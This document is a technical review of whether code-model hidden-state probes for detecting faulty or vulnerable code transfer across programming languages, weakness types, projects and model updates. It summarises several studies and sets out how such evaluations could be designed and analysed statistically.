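Most of the labelled faults used to train correctness probes come from Python programs, so a team working in Java or C++ would need a probe that transfers from Python. Such transfer is plausible because a loop does the same job in Python as in Java, and a code model trained on both languages may represent it in much the same way.

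### What code models share across languages

*How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (Kargaran, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared how two Llama models represent 581 programs, each written in seven languages. The study averaged the token states of each program into one vector, then counted how often a program was closer to its own translation than to any other program. Just before the final layer, this happened about 90% of the time on average. C#, Java and C++ aligned well with the other languages, while Python aligned less well. The translations used the same variable names, which probably made them easier to match.

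The team then switched off neurons, the single units within a layer, that were active mainly for one language. In Llama 3.1, this usually hurt predictions in that language most. The damage was less language-specific for Java and C#, probably because the model processes them largely with neurons it also uses for other languages. *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs* (2025) also reports language-specific and universal neurons, and finds shared concepts in the middle layers.

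There is also evidence that a correction can carry over to another language. *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering* (2024) describes adding vectors to a small model's hidden states to push it from a wrong prediction of a variable's type towards the right one. Vectors built from TypeScript worked nearly as well on Python as vectors built from Python, and vice versa. The two languages have similar type systems, so this pair is a favourable case for transfer.

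A model can represent the same concept in two languages without sharing a signal that code is wrong. For example, a model's internal state for a Python loop that runs one step too far may be very close to its state for the correct Java loop, because both add up the items in a list. Kargaran and colleagues' measure would count this as a match even if nothing in the states distinguished the faulty loop from a correct one. The distances that Huang and colleagues measured between languages in PtTrust's features have the same limitation. To find out whether a fault signal carries over, researchers have to train a detector on faults in one language and test it on faults in another.

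### Fine-tuning on one language and testing on another

In *Cross-lingual Transfer in Programming Languages*, Baltaji, Pujar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CodeT5, a small code model, on one language at a time and tested it on up to 41 languages. Fine-tuning changes the model's own weights.

| Task | Same language | Different language | No fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do two programs do the same thing? (F1) | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.49 |
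| Repair a damaged program (similarity to the original) | 0.98 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Does the program compile or load? (F1) | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| Which algorithms does the program need? (F1) | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.01 |

Training on another language was better than no training for every task, but the loss was large for the two tasks that involve errors. On compilation errors, the fine-tuned models may have done little more than flag most programs. Their average cross-language F1 scores for ten target languages all lie between 0.64 and 0.66, and flagging every program would give an F1 of 0.67 if half of the test programs fail to compile. Transfer is also hard for compilation errors because each language has its own rules about what compiles.

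Some languages transferred much worse than others. A model trained on C++ to recognise equivalent programs scored an F1 of 0.95 on C++, while models trained on other languages averaged 0.79. Python was the worst of six major languages to train on for that task, and the worst of ten to test on across all four tasks. This is discouraging for probes trained on Python labels, although Python was the second-best language to train on for repair. Similarity between languages did not reliably predict transfer. Training on Ruby worked very well for Crystal, whose syntax Ruby inspired, but training on Haskell worked better for COBOL than training on Fortran did.

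F1 can stay stable even when a detector fails completely. In *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on artificial C and C++ programs with known security weaknesses and tested it on 2,740 Java samples, 1,325 of them safe.

| Training on C and C++ | Recall | False-alarm rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
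| None | 0.830 | 0.763 | 0.653 |
| About 3,100 examples | 0.948 | 0.866 | 0.688 |
| About 70,700 examples | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.681 |

With the most training data, the model flagged every Java sample, yet its F1 was higher than before training. Chen and colleagues believe it had memorised surface cues, such as the names of C functions, and so flagged harmless Java code that looked similar. As evidence, they took the model trained on 3,100 examples and, without retraining it, gave it the Java samples as syntax trees instead of ordinary text. The false-alarm rate fell from 0.866 to 0.583. Recall also fell, to 0.723, but the gap between recall and false alarms widened from 0.08 to 0.14. The model therefore separated vulnerable from safe code somewhat better, rather than just flagging fewer samples, but it still did so poorly.

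Some cross-language results are better. *Verify Before You Fix* (2026) reports F1 scores of 0.74–0.78 for a vulnerability detector moved between Java, Python and C++, compared with 0.88–0.91 within one language. The paper attributes this transfer to a shared format for the code's structure. That explanation is doubtful, because from C++ to Java a detector that used only structure scored 0.52, while one that used only the code's meaning scored 0.71.

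### The same problems in three languages

Unlike the experiments above, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (Campos, Klassert and Ulges, 2026) tests probes on frozen models. It is the cleanest such test available because only the language changes. Qwen3-Coder and GPT-OSS-20B each wrote ten solutions to each of 454 LiveCodeBench problems in Python, C++ and Java. All three languages used the same split of problems into training and test sets, so a probe trained on Python solutions was never tested on a Java solution to a problem from its training data.

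Each model was asked whether its program was correct, and a linear probe was trained on the hidden state from which the model would answer. When tested on the language it was trained on, the probe had an average AUROC of 0.878 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.859 for GPT-OSS-20B. In a new language, the average fell to 0.790 and 0.693, respectively. The probes kept about 77% and 54% of their margin over chance (0.5), much like the probes that Klassert moved between benchmarks.

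The probability the model gave to the answer "yes" needs no labels, and it scored almost as well in a new language (0.755 for Qwen3-Coder and 0.691 for GPT-OSS-20B). The probe still led by 0.035 for Qwen3-Coder, which was not statistically significant, and by practically zero for GPT-OSS-20B. A team with only Python labels would therefore gain little from this probe on Java code. A direction built with the method of Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues transferred better for Qwen3-Coder, falling only from 0.807 to 0.799, but not for GPT-OSS-20B.

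Like other whole-program probes, these may reach a high AUROC by recognising difficult problems. Campos and colleagues therefore also measured how often a probe ranked a correct program above an incorrect one for the same problem. They compared states from three points: the end of the prompt, the end of the code, and the later request to judge the code. Each cell gives the average AUROC in the training language, then the average in a new one.

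| Model | State used | All programs | Programs for the same problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder | End of prompt | 0.891 → 0.755 | 0.514 → 0.531 |
| Qwen3-Coder | End of code | 0.895 → 0.795 | 0.620 → 0.627 |
| Qwen3-Coder | Request to judge | 0.886 → 0.779 | 0.553 → 0.540 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | End of prompt | 0.720 → 0.669 | 0.524 → 0.478 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | End of code | 0.864 → 0.673 | 0.781 → 0.623 |
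| GPT-OSS-20B | Request to judge | 0.851 → 0.704 | 0.772 → 0.609 |

The state at the end of the prompt can't distinguish between answers to the same problem, because the model hasn't written any yet. For Qwen3-Coder, it still predicted correctness almost as well as the state at the end of the code, so most of that model's signal was about the problem rather than the program.

The last column is the best evidence so far that something about the program itself carries over. Using the state at the end of the code, both models' probes ranked the correct program higher in about 62 of 100 pairs after a change of language. Qwen3-Coder's probe did as well as it had in the training language. GPT-OSS-20B's signal was much stronger in the training language, but it lost more than half of its margin over chance. The remaining signal may reflect a program's length or general approach rather than the fault.

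### Can a smaller set of directions transfer better?

Campos and colleagues also tried to predict whether a model's own yes-or-no verdict on a program was right. This differs from predicting whether the program is correct, because a model can be right to reject a faulty program. Ordinary probes transferred unevenly across languages. For Qwen3-Coder, a probe trained on C++ had an AUROC of 0.874 on C++ but only 0.636 on Python and 0.701 on Java.

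To improve on this, the team searched for the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. They took two programs, b and s, and replaced part of b's state with the corresponding part of s's:

h′ = h(b) + RRᵀ(h(s) − h(b)).

The columns of R are six directions in the hidden state. Training adjusts them until the model, while processing b, gives the verdict it would have given for s. A small classifier then predicts the verdict from only the six numbers Rᵀh, and the classifier's confidence is used to estimate whether that verdict is right.

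When trained on C++, this version was less accurate on C++ (0.814) but better on Python (0.731) and Java (0.761). For Qwen3-Coder, it beat the best conventional method by an average of 0.042 across all language pairs. Probes on six random directions did much worse, so using fewer numbers was not enough by itself. Yoo and Skapars had similarly found that a restricted deception probe transferred well only with the right components. But this version's advantage did not extend to GPT-OSS-20B, or to predicting whether the program was correct.

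### New types of weakness

Researchers sort security bugs into standard types, so they can also test whether fault signals carry over from one type to another. Wiryadi (2026), in *Activation Probes Surface Code-Security Signals that the Model's Output Misses*, trained one linear probe for each of five open models on pairs of Python functions, each pair made up of a vulnerable function and its fixed version. The training pairs covered four types: SQL injection, where an attacker's input becomes part of a database command; command injection; cross-site scripting; and path traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the intended folder.

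Wiryadi then tested the probes, without retraining them, on publicly disclosed vulnerabilities from the PatchEval collection. The main test used 147 Python vulnerabilities of other types, each fixed by changing a single function. A probe succeeded if it scored the vulnerable function higher than the fixed version, so guessing would succeed half the time. The table also shows results for larger sets that include fixes to several functions.

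| Model | Familiar types (169) | New types (234) | New types, one function (147) | Best prompt, one function (147) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 75.9% | 66.4% | 61.2% | 57.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | 79.8% | 69.4% | 66.2% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 33B | 64.5% | 61.6% | 60.8% | 44.7% |
| Devstral-Small | 67.1% | 64.7% | 66.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 66.3% | 66.7% | 63.4% | 56.2% |

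All five probes beat chance on new weakness types by more than luck would explain, though the weakest ranked 61% of 147 pairs correctly, only about 16 more than expected from guessing. On the larger sets, the probes for the two Qwen models lost about ten percentage points on new types, while the others lost three points or less.

The last column comes from asking the same model whether each function was vulnerable and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes". The probe's lead over the best prompt was significant only for DeepSeek-Coder. Prompting is also a weak comparison for these fairly small models. Newer models can find unknown vulnerabilities in real systems on their own.

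Wiryadi doesn't report a simpler baseline, such as comparing the two functions' lengths. Security fixes often add a check, so picking the shorter function as the vulnerable one might beat chance. When prompted without examples, DeepSeek-Coder gave the vulnerable function the higher probability in only 33.6% of pairs. Reversing its answers would have identified the vulnerable function about 66% of the time, more often than its probe did, so a simple difference between the two versions, such as extra security code, may be enough to tell them apart.

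The test covers real code but gives little evidence of how the probes would perform on a given project. Wiryadi kept each repository entirely in either the training or the evaluation data, but doesn't name the projects in the 147 cases or report results for each project. The test is also limited to Python. In preliminary runs, the probes scored at chance on weakness types found mainly in C and C++, and Wiryadi leaves open whether the language, the small sample or the type of weakness was responsible.

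### Ranking a pair and judging a single function

The language is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because Melo, Catarino and colleagues (2026) found a clear signal in C code. In *When Models Know but Can't Linearly Say*, they studied eight models on three collections of vulnerable C functions and their fixes. They subtracted the average state of the fixed functions from that of the vulnerable ones and used the result as a direction. In 87–88% of held-out pairs, the vulnerable version lay further along that direction.

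A direction learned from one family of weaknesses, such as memory errors, also ranked pairs from another family correctly 84% of the time on average. The rate was lowest for injection attacks, at 70–75%. These rates are much higher than Wiryadi's, but Melo and colleagues trained and tested within the same collection, while Wiryadi changed both the collection and the weakness types. Melo and colleagues also split the data by pair, not by project, so functions from one project could appear in both the training and test data.

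The same states were far less useful for judging one function at a time, where the best AUROC was only 0.648. Both results can hold because, in these data, the differences between functions were mostly larger than the difference a fix made. Suppose one function scores 5.1 before its fix and 5.0 after it, while an unrelated safe function scores 7. The direction ranks the two versions correctly, but any cut-off that flags the vulnerable version also flags the unrelated function.

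This limits what we can conclude from a success rate on pairs, because a reviewer with a single function usually has no fixed version to compare it with. Melo and colleagues suggest using the direction on proposed code changes instead, since each change comes with before and after versions.

Even that use depends on what the direction measures. In one of the three collections, which has 1,618 pairs, the vulnerable functions were on average 20% longer than their fixed versions. After the team removed the effect of length, the AUROC for single functions stayed at 0.64–0.66, but this doesn't show how much length contributed to the ranking of pairs. The team also acknowledges that the direction may partly detect that someone has edited the code. To rule this out, they would need pairs from harmless edits, such as tidying a function without changing its behavior, and few such pairs exist for C.

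### Predicting insecure code from the prompt

Sternfeld, Dolamic and Kucharavy (2026), in *Minimal Prompt Perturbations Lead to Code Vulnerabilities*, predicted whether a model was about to write insecure code, whereas the vulnerability probes above were applied to code that a model only read. They made small changes to a security benchmark's prompts, such as replacing one letter or token, and had CodeLlama, DeepSeek-Coder and Qwen3-Coder write programs in C, C++, Go, JavaScript and Python. They then tested whether each program worked and whether it was secure.

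Tiny changes to a prompt could make the generated code less secure. One prompt asked DeepSeek-Coder for a function that unpacks an archive. With the original wording, the model included a check that stopped files from being written outside the chosen folder. When the researchers changed "otherwise," to "otherwiseV", the model left out the check.

The probes used the hidden state at the end of the prompt to predict whether the resulting program would be both functional and secure, with an average AUROC of about 0.70. They did better on weaknesses that arise when a program fails to check its input (0.753) than on those caused by one unsafe choice, such as a weak encryption setting (0.674). Sternfeld and colleagues suggest that a model may determine early whether to include a check, while it selects a setting only when it reaches that point in the code.

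None of these probes was trained on one language and tested on another. The team fitted a separate probe for each combination of model, language and weakness type, so the results in five languages show only that the method can be repeated. Each probe was also trained and tested on variants of the same prompts. This prevents it from succeeding just by recognising a hard task, but it may have learned which words matter in a particular prompt, which would be no use for another task.

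### Code written and code read

In some of the studies in this section, the model wrote the code, and in others it processed code from elsewhere.

| Study | Where the code came from | What changed at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Campos and colleagues | The model wrote it | Programming language |
| Sternfeld and colleagues | The model was about to write it | Small details of the prompt |
| Baltaji and colleagues | The model read it | Programming language |
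| Chen and colleagues | The model read it | Programming language and data set |
| *Verify Before You Fix* | The model read it | Programming language |
| Wiryadi | The model read it | Weakness type and data set |
| Melo and colleagues | The model read it | Weakness type |

A left-to-right model computes the same state for a token whether it produced that token or received it as input, as long as all the earlier text is the same. The difference therefore doesn't come from how the model computes its states. Campos and colleagues relied on this when they replayed finished programs through the model to recover its states from when it wrote them.

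Code that a model writes differs from human code that it reviews, and so does the context. The model assigned fairly high probability to the tokens in its own mistakes, but it may assign low probability to those in a human developer's mistake. A model writing a program also has the task description, while a model reviewing code may have only the function. A probe trained on vulnerabilities in human-written code could therefore miss the faults that a coding model tends to produce. The research on summaries and dialogue that Klassert cites also suggests this.

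Neither kind of evidence shows whether fault signals carry over to code that models write for real projects. The vulnerability pairs include real software, but people wrote most or all of it. Campos and colleagues used programs that the models had written, but these were answers to contest problems. Wiryadi's probes are meant to check the output of coding agents, but testing them on that output is left to future work.

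## Which reasons for doubt apply to internal-state predictors, and what test would answer them?

Some of the causes that made defect predictors fail on new projects hardly apply to probes, while others fully apply. Probes also have two problems that older predictors did not. They depend on one model's hidden states, and that model may have been trained on the test code.

### Reasons to expect better transfer

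Many of Nam and Kim's project pairs had no metrics similar enough to match. Probes don't have this problem because Code Llama represents every line, in any project or language, with the same 8,192 features, computed by the same network. The values of those features can still differ between projects, as PtTrust's did between data sets.

The language model has also learned from a huge number of projects, and pooling projects was one of the few remedies that helped defect predictors. A probe's inputs benefit from that broad training, but the probe learns to link them to faults only from its labelled examples, which in PtTrust's case were 368 short Python tasks. If most faults in those tasks are in loop conditions, the probe may learn to rate loop conditions as risky, however much code the language model was trained on. In Qiu and colleagues' experiment, pretrained features raised accuracy but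 hardly changed how much of it was lost on moving to another project.

The most important difference is probably the source of the mistakes. A classical predictor learns from one team's bug history, which reflects both the developers' habits and how they record fixes. A probe for generated code learns from the mistakes of a single model, which generates the code for every project. If the model tends to omit checks for empty lists, it may do so in both banking software and a game. The labels also come from tests, so they depend less on how a team writes its commit messages. The relation between the predictor's inputs and the faults could therefore be more stable across projects than it was between, say, Bugzilla and Maven.

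This argument doesn't help detectors of bugs written by humans, such as Rozanov's and LLMAO. It is also weaker for projects with unusual requirements. For example, a company's internal library can cause mistakes that don't occur in programming exercises.

### Doubts that apply equally

The share of faulty code still varies between settings. In Huang and colleagues' data, Code Llama got 44 of 164 HumanEval problems wrong (27%) and 136 of 250 translations wrong (54%), so a cut-off that suits the first set is unlikely to suit the second.

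Research outside programming shows how badly a probe's cut-off can transfer. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four models to detect harmful requests. A cut-off that caught 90% of the unsafe requests in one data set caught only 19–34% of those in another. The probes' AUROC on the second set was 0.67–0.84, so they still ranked requests better than chance.

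The same experiment shows how a classifier can rely on surface cues instead of the property of interest. Tsatsos trained a simple classifier on short sequences of characters in the requests, without access to a model's hidden states. On the first data set, where safe and unsafe requests contain the same alarming words, the probes scored clearly higher (0.88–0.93, compared with 0.73). On the second, the simple classifier scored 0.64, and the weakest probe scored only 0.03 higher.

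In code, the equivalent cues are a line's length, its position in the program and whether it contains words such as "if" and "for". PtTrust's evaluation has no length baseline. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey* recommended that every new cross-project study include its two size rules. A similar rule for lines would take a few minutes to write.

### What happens when the model changes

A company can't reuse a probe on an unrelated model, because the hidden states differ. But the probe may still work on a further-trained version of its original model, and several studies from 2026 tested this.

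Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on two models for four properties, including harmful requests and personal data, then changed the models and applied the same probes without retraining them. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1–3% of cases. Fine-tuning with small added sets of weights lowered it by that much in 43–54% of cases and left it below 0.70 in about one in seven. These cases are combinations of property, layer, update and training sample on just two models, so they are far from independent.

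Tsatsos got a more encouraging result with models that had been retrained more heavily, into either chat versions or "distilled" versions, which learn from text written by a stronger model. The probes' AUROC changed by between −0.015 and +0.053 across both data sets, even though the direction that separates safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17–35°.

Both can be true because a linear probe gives a state x the score w·x + b, so any movement at right angles to w leaves the score unchanged. If the two classes form equal round clouds and the direction from one to the other rotates away from w by an angle θ, the probe keeps a fraction cos θ of their separation. For 30°, that fraction is 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 only to about 0.87. On the distilled models, the probes did slightly better than this, keeping 88–98% of the separation.

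The cut-off was less stable than the ranking. On the original models, the probes at their default setting wrongly flagged 29–42% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 38–68% on the distilled models.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained on XSTest, a set of prompts that Duan also used for the most stable of Duan's four probes. That probe lost 0.05 or more in 8% of Duan's cases, compared with 57% for the probe that detects personal data. Duan suggests that fine-tuning more easily displaces narrow properties, such as whether a text contains a phone number. A fault in one line may also be a narrow property, but nobody appears to have tested a line-level predictor this way.

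The nearest evidence from code concerns a different property. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a probe to identify which of several tasks in a prompt belonged to a given name. The probe's accuracy fell from 86% to 71% as the model went through reinforcement learning on programming problems. A probe refitted at each stage reached 79% at the end, recovering only about half of the loss. In Duan's experiments, retrained probes typically recovered 98% of their loss.

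Probes that predict whether a model will get a task right can also remain accurate through a long period of further training. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) reports that one probe, trained at step 200,000, still had an AUROC of about 0.75 on the final version of the model. The AUROC of a probe with a different design fell from 0.67 to 0.56, so how well a probe holds its accuracy depends partly on how it is built.

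The choice of token may also matter. *Represented but misread* (2026) finds that probes for a text's authorship, when trained on states within the text, transferred from base models to their final versions with little loss. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, even probes trained on the final version did worse than probes on the base model in four of six model families on at least one set of texts. This is mildly encouraging for predictors that use the state at the end of each line, and less so for whole-program probes that use the state from which the model would give a verdict.

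A team can refit a probe without labelling new code by running its old labelled programs through the new model, recording the new states and training again. Duan found a method that uses no labels. It runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and learns a map from the new states back to the old ones, so that the old probe can use them. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or returned it above 0.70.

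For generated code, however, an update also changes which model writes the programs, and the new model may make mistakes that the old model's programs don't contain. To separate this effect from the change in hidden states, a team could first test the probe on the old model's programs run through the new model, which changes only the hidden states. The team could then test it on programs that the new model has written.

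### Has the model already seen the test code?

PtTrust's only test on real projects used Defects4J, which first appeared in 2014. *Are Large Language Models Memorizing Bug Benchmarks?* (Ramos, Canelas and colleagues, 2024) found 80% of Defects4J's repositories in The Stack, a collection of public code used to train StarCoder2 and other models.

A model can train on a file without memorising it. To test for memorisation, Ramos and colleagues gave models part of a corrected file and checked whether the models predicted the next five tokens exactly. They compared Defects4J with GitBug-Java, a newer benchmark meant to reduce leakage, and with Java projects from 2024.

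| Model | Defects4J | GitBug-Java | Java projects from 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen-Multi 6B | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Code Llama 7B | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44% | 38% | 38% |

CodeGen-Multi, the oldest model, had clearly memorised much of Defects4J. The gap between Defects4J and new code is much smaller for Code Llama (11 points) and StarCoder2 (4 points), two of the model families used with PtTrust. Part of that gap may exist because well-known projects contain more conventional code. But PtTrust used larger versions of both models, and larger models tended to predict slightly more sequences correctly.

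Memorisation could make a fault detector look better than it is. If a model has memorised the correct version of a file, its internal states may change when a line differs from that version. A probe for human bugs could detect this change, which would disappear on a company's private code. The effect on PtTrust is harder to predict, because a model that has memorised a fix will often write it correctly, and that repair is then excluded from the set of faulty programs. Partial memorisation may also help the token-probability baseline, and Defects4J is the only test on which that baseline ranked lines better than PtTrust.

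A newer benchmark doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because even if a bug is newer than the model, the code around it may have been in the training data. The Stack contains 39–61% of GitBug-Java's repositories, depending on the version. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which covers 83 software-engineering benchmarks, lists shared repositories as one cause of leakage, alongside direct copies of a benchmark in the training data.

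Researchers have tried two remedies, one of which is to use only recent bugs. The evaluation of *BRIEF* (2026), an automatic repair method, included 41 Java bugs from 11 projects, all created after the release of DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the two models tested. The other, GPT-6-Luna, was too new for such a benchmark to exist yet.

The other remedy is to rewrite the code containing old bugs without changing what it does, for example by renaming variables. *CausalRepair* (2026) uses a collection of such rewrites, Defects4J-Trans, to check for memorisation. A detector that does much worse on the rewritten versions may have relied on memory, but the rewriting could also have made the code look unnatural. Applying the same changes to code the model has never seen would help distinguish these explanations. If performance falls equally on the old and unseen code, memory is probably not the cause.

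### A test for each doubt

| Doubt | Test |
|---|---|
| The probe may work only on the projects in its training data | Hold out whole projects, including their forks and copied files, and report each one separately |
| Language and task may have changed together | Change project, language and task one at a time |
| The target may simply be hard | Train a second probe on labels from the target and compare the two |
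| The probe may respond to surface cues | Rank the same lines by length, position and token probability |
| The share of faulty lines may differ | Report the ranking within each program, and precision at a cut-off chosen in advance |
| The researchers may have tuned the method to the target | Fix the layer, features and cut-off before looking at target labels |
| The next model update may break the probe | Apply the old probe and a refitted one to the updated model |
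| The model may have memorised the code | Use projects that are newer than the model's training data, or private |

The local probe must be trained on about as many labels as the transferred one. Otherwise, a difference in their results could reflect the amount of training data. The local probe must also be tested on programs outside its training data, as the transferred probe is.

Fixing choices such as the layer in advance makes a large difference to measured accuracy. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted difference-of-averages directions on MBPP+ and tested them on BigCodeBench. Average accuracy was 35% with the layer chosen in advance and 49% with the layer that did best on the test data. For directions fitted on artificial tasks, the figures were 22% and 41%. Guessing is right 25% of the time, so these directions appeared useful only when the layer was chosen afterwards.

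A stricter test can still allow some labels from the target project or language. Many teams could label 50 lines, which might be enough to find a better layer or cut-off. But the test must use different lines from those used for tuning, and the results must include performance both with and without that tuning.

Huang and colleagues have already identified the feature that stood out on faulty lines in each model: feature 121 in Code Llama, 44 in StarCoder2 and 63 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Testing those features on new projects with the same trained autoencoders would not require choosing a layer or feature again.

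### Separating the language from the task

Suppose a team has labelled faults in Python programs that a model wrote from descriptions, and wants to know whether the probe also works on Java repairs. HumanEvalPack has the same problems in both languages, with correct and buggy versions, so the team can test all four combinations of language and task. It keeps every version of a problem in the same data split. It also excludes HumanEvalPack and all Java code from the data used to train the autoencoder that produces the probe's features, because the autoencoder might otherwise have learned to recognise faulty Java.

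The AUROCs below are invented. Each is the chance that a faulty line ranks above a sound line in the same program. Each cell lists the AUROC for the probe trained on Python writing tasks, then the AUROC for a probe trained on labels from that cell.

| Task | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| Writing from a description | 0.80 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.79 |
| Repairing a buggy program | 0.66 / 0.72 | 0.58 / 0.70 |

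The transferred probe scores 0.80 on Python writing and 0.58 on Java repair, a drop of 0.22. Transfer accounts for 0.12 of that drop, because even a probe trained on Java repairs reaches only 0.70. The other 0.10 arises because faults in Java repairs are harder to find. Without the result for the Java-trained probe, the whole drop would look like a loss from transfer.

The other two cells give the loss from each change alone, which is 0.79 − 0.74 = 0.05 for language and 0.72 − 0.66 = 0.06 for task. Together these account for 0.11 of the total loss, leaving 0.01 for any extra difficulty when both change at once. If that remainder were large, success on each change separately would be weak evidence of success on both together.

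PtTrust's published results include no equivalent of the second number for any cell, and no cell in which only the language changes. The grid needs three more probes and their labels, which is a modest amount of work for benchmark problems of this size.

### Why projects are the unit

The grid covers language and task but doesn't test transfer to new projects. To test that, the team needs several real projects, and the number of projects matters far more than the number of lines.

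Suppose a study tests a probe on 40 faulty programs from each of five unseen projects. The line the probe ranks highest is faulty in 90%, 85%, 80%, 30% and 15% of the programs in the respective projects. When lines are ranked by token probability instead, the top line is faulty in 50% of the programs in every project. The probe beats this baseline on three of the five projects.

If the projects are a random sample, the exact 95% interval for the share of all projects on which the probe would win runs from about 15% to 95%. The lower limit is the value of p at which three or more wins would occur only 2.5% of the time:

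10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵ = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.147.

At the upper limit, 0.947, three or fewer wins would be equally rare. The result is compatible with a probe that helps nearly always or only rarely.

The probe's first choice was right in 120 of 200 programs, or 60%. Programs from the same project share libraries and conventions, so the probe tends to succeed or fail on many of them together. An ordinary confidence interval, which runs from 53% to 67%, treats the 200 programs as independent and so makes the evidence look much stronger than it is.

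Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where n is the total number of programs, m the number per project, and ρ measures how alike the results within a project are, from 0 (no more than chance) to 1 (identical). In this example ρ is about 0.45, so the 200 programs are worth about 11 independent ones. More programs from the same five projects would hardly help. However large m becomes, the effective sample size can't exceed the number of projects divided by ρ, which is again about 11. The same applies to lines, and more strongly, because lines in one program also depend on each other.

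The interval narrows slowly as projects are added. Twelve wins out of 20 would give a range of 36% to 81%. Five wins out of five would put the lower limit at only 48%, and raising it above 80% would take at least 17 projects, even if all were wins.

Defects4J 2.0 contains 17 projects, so Huang and colleagues could have reported up to 17 separate results instead of one average. Those projects are well known, and many models have trained on their code. The newer bugs used to evaluate *BRIEF* partly avoid this problem, but there are only 41 of them in 11 projects. With fewer than four bugs per project on average, a single bug could determine whether a project counts as a success.
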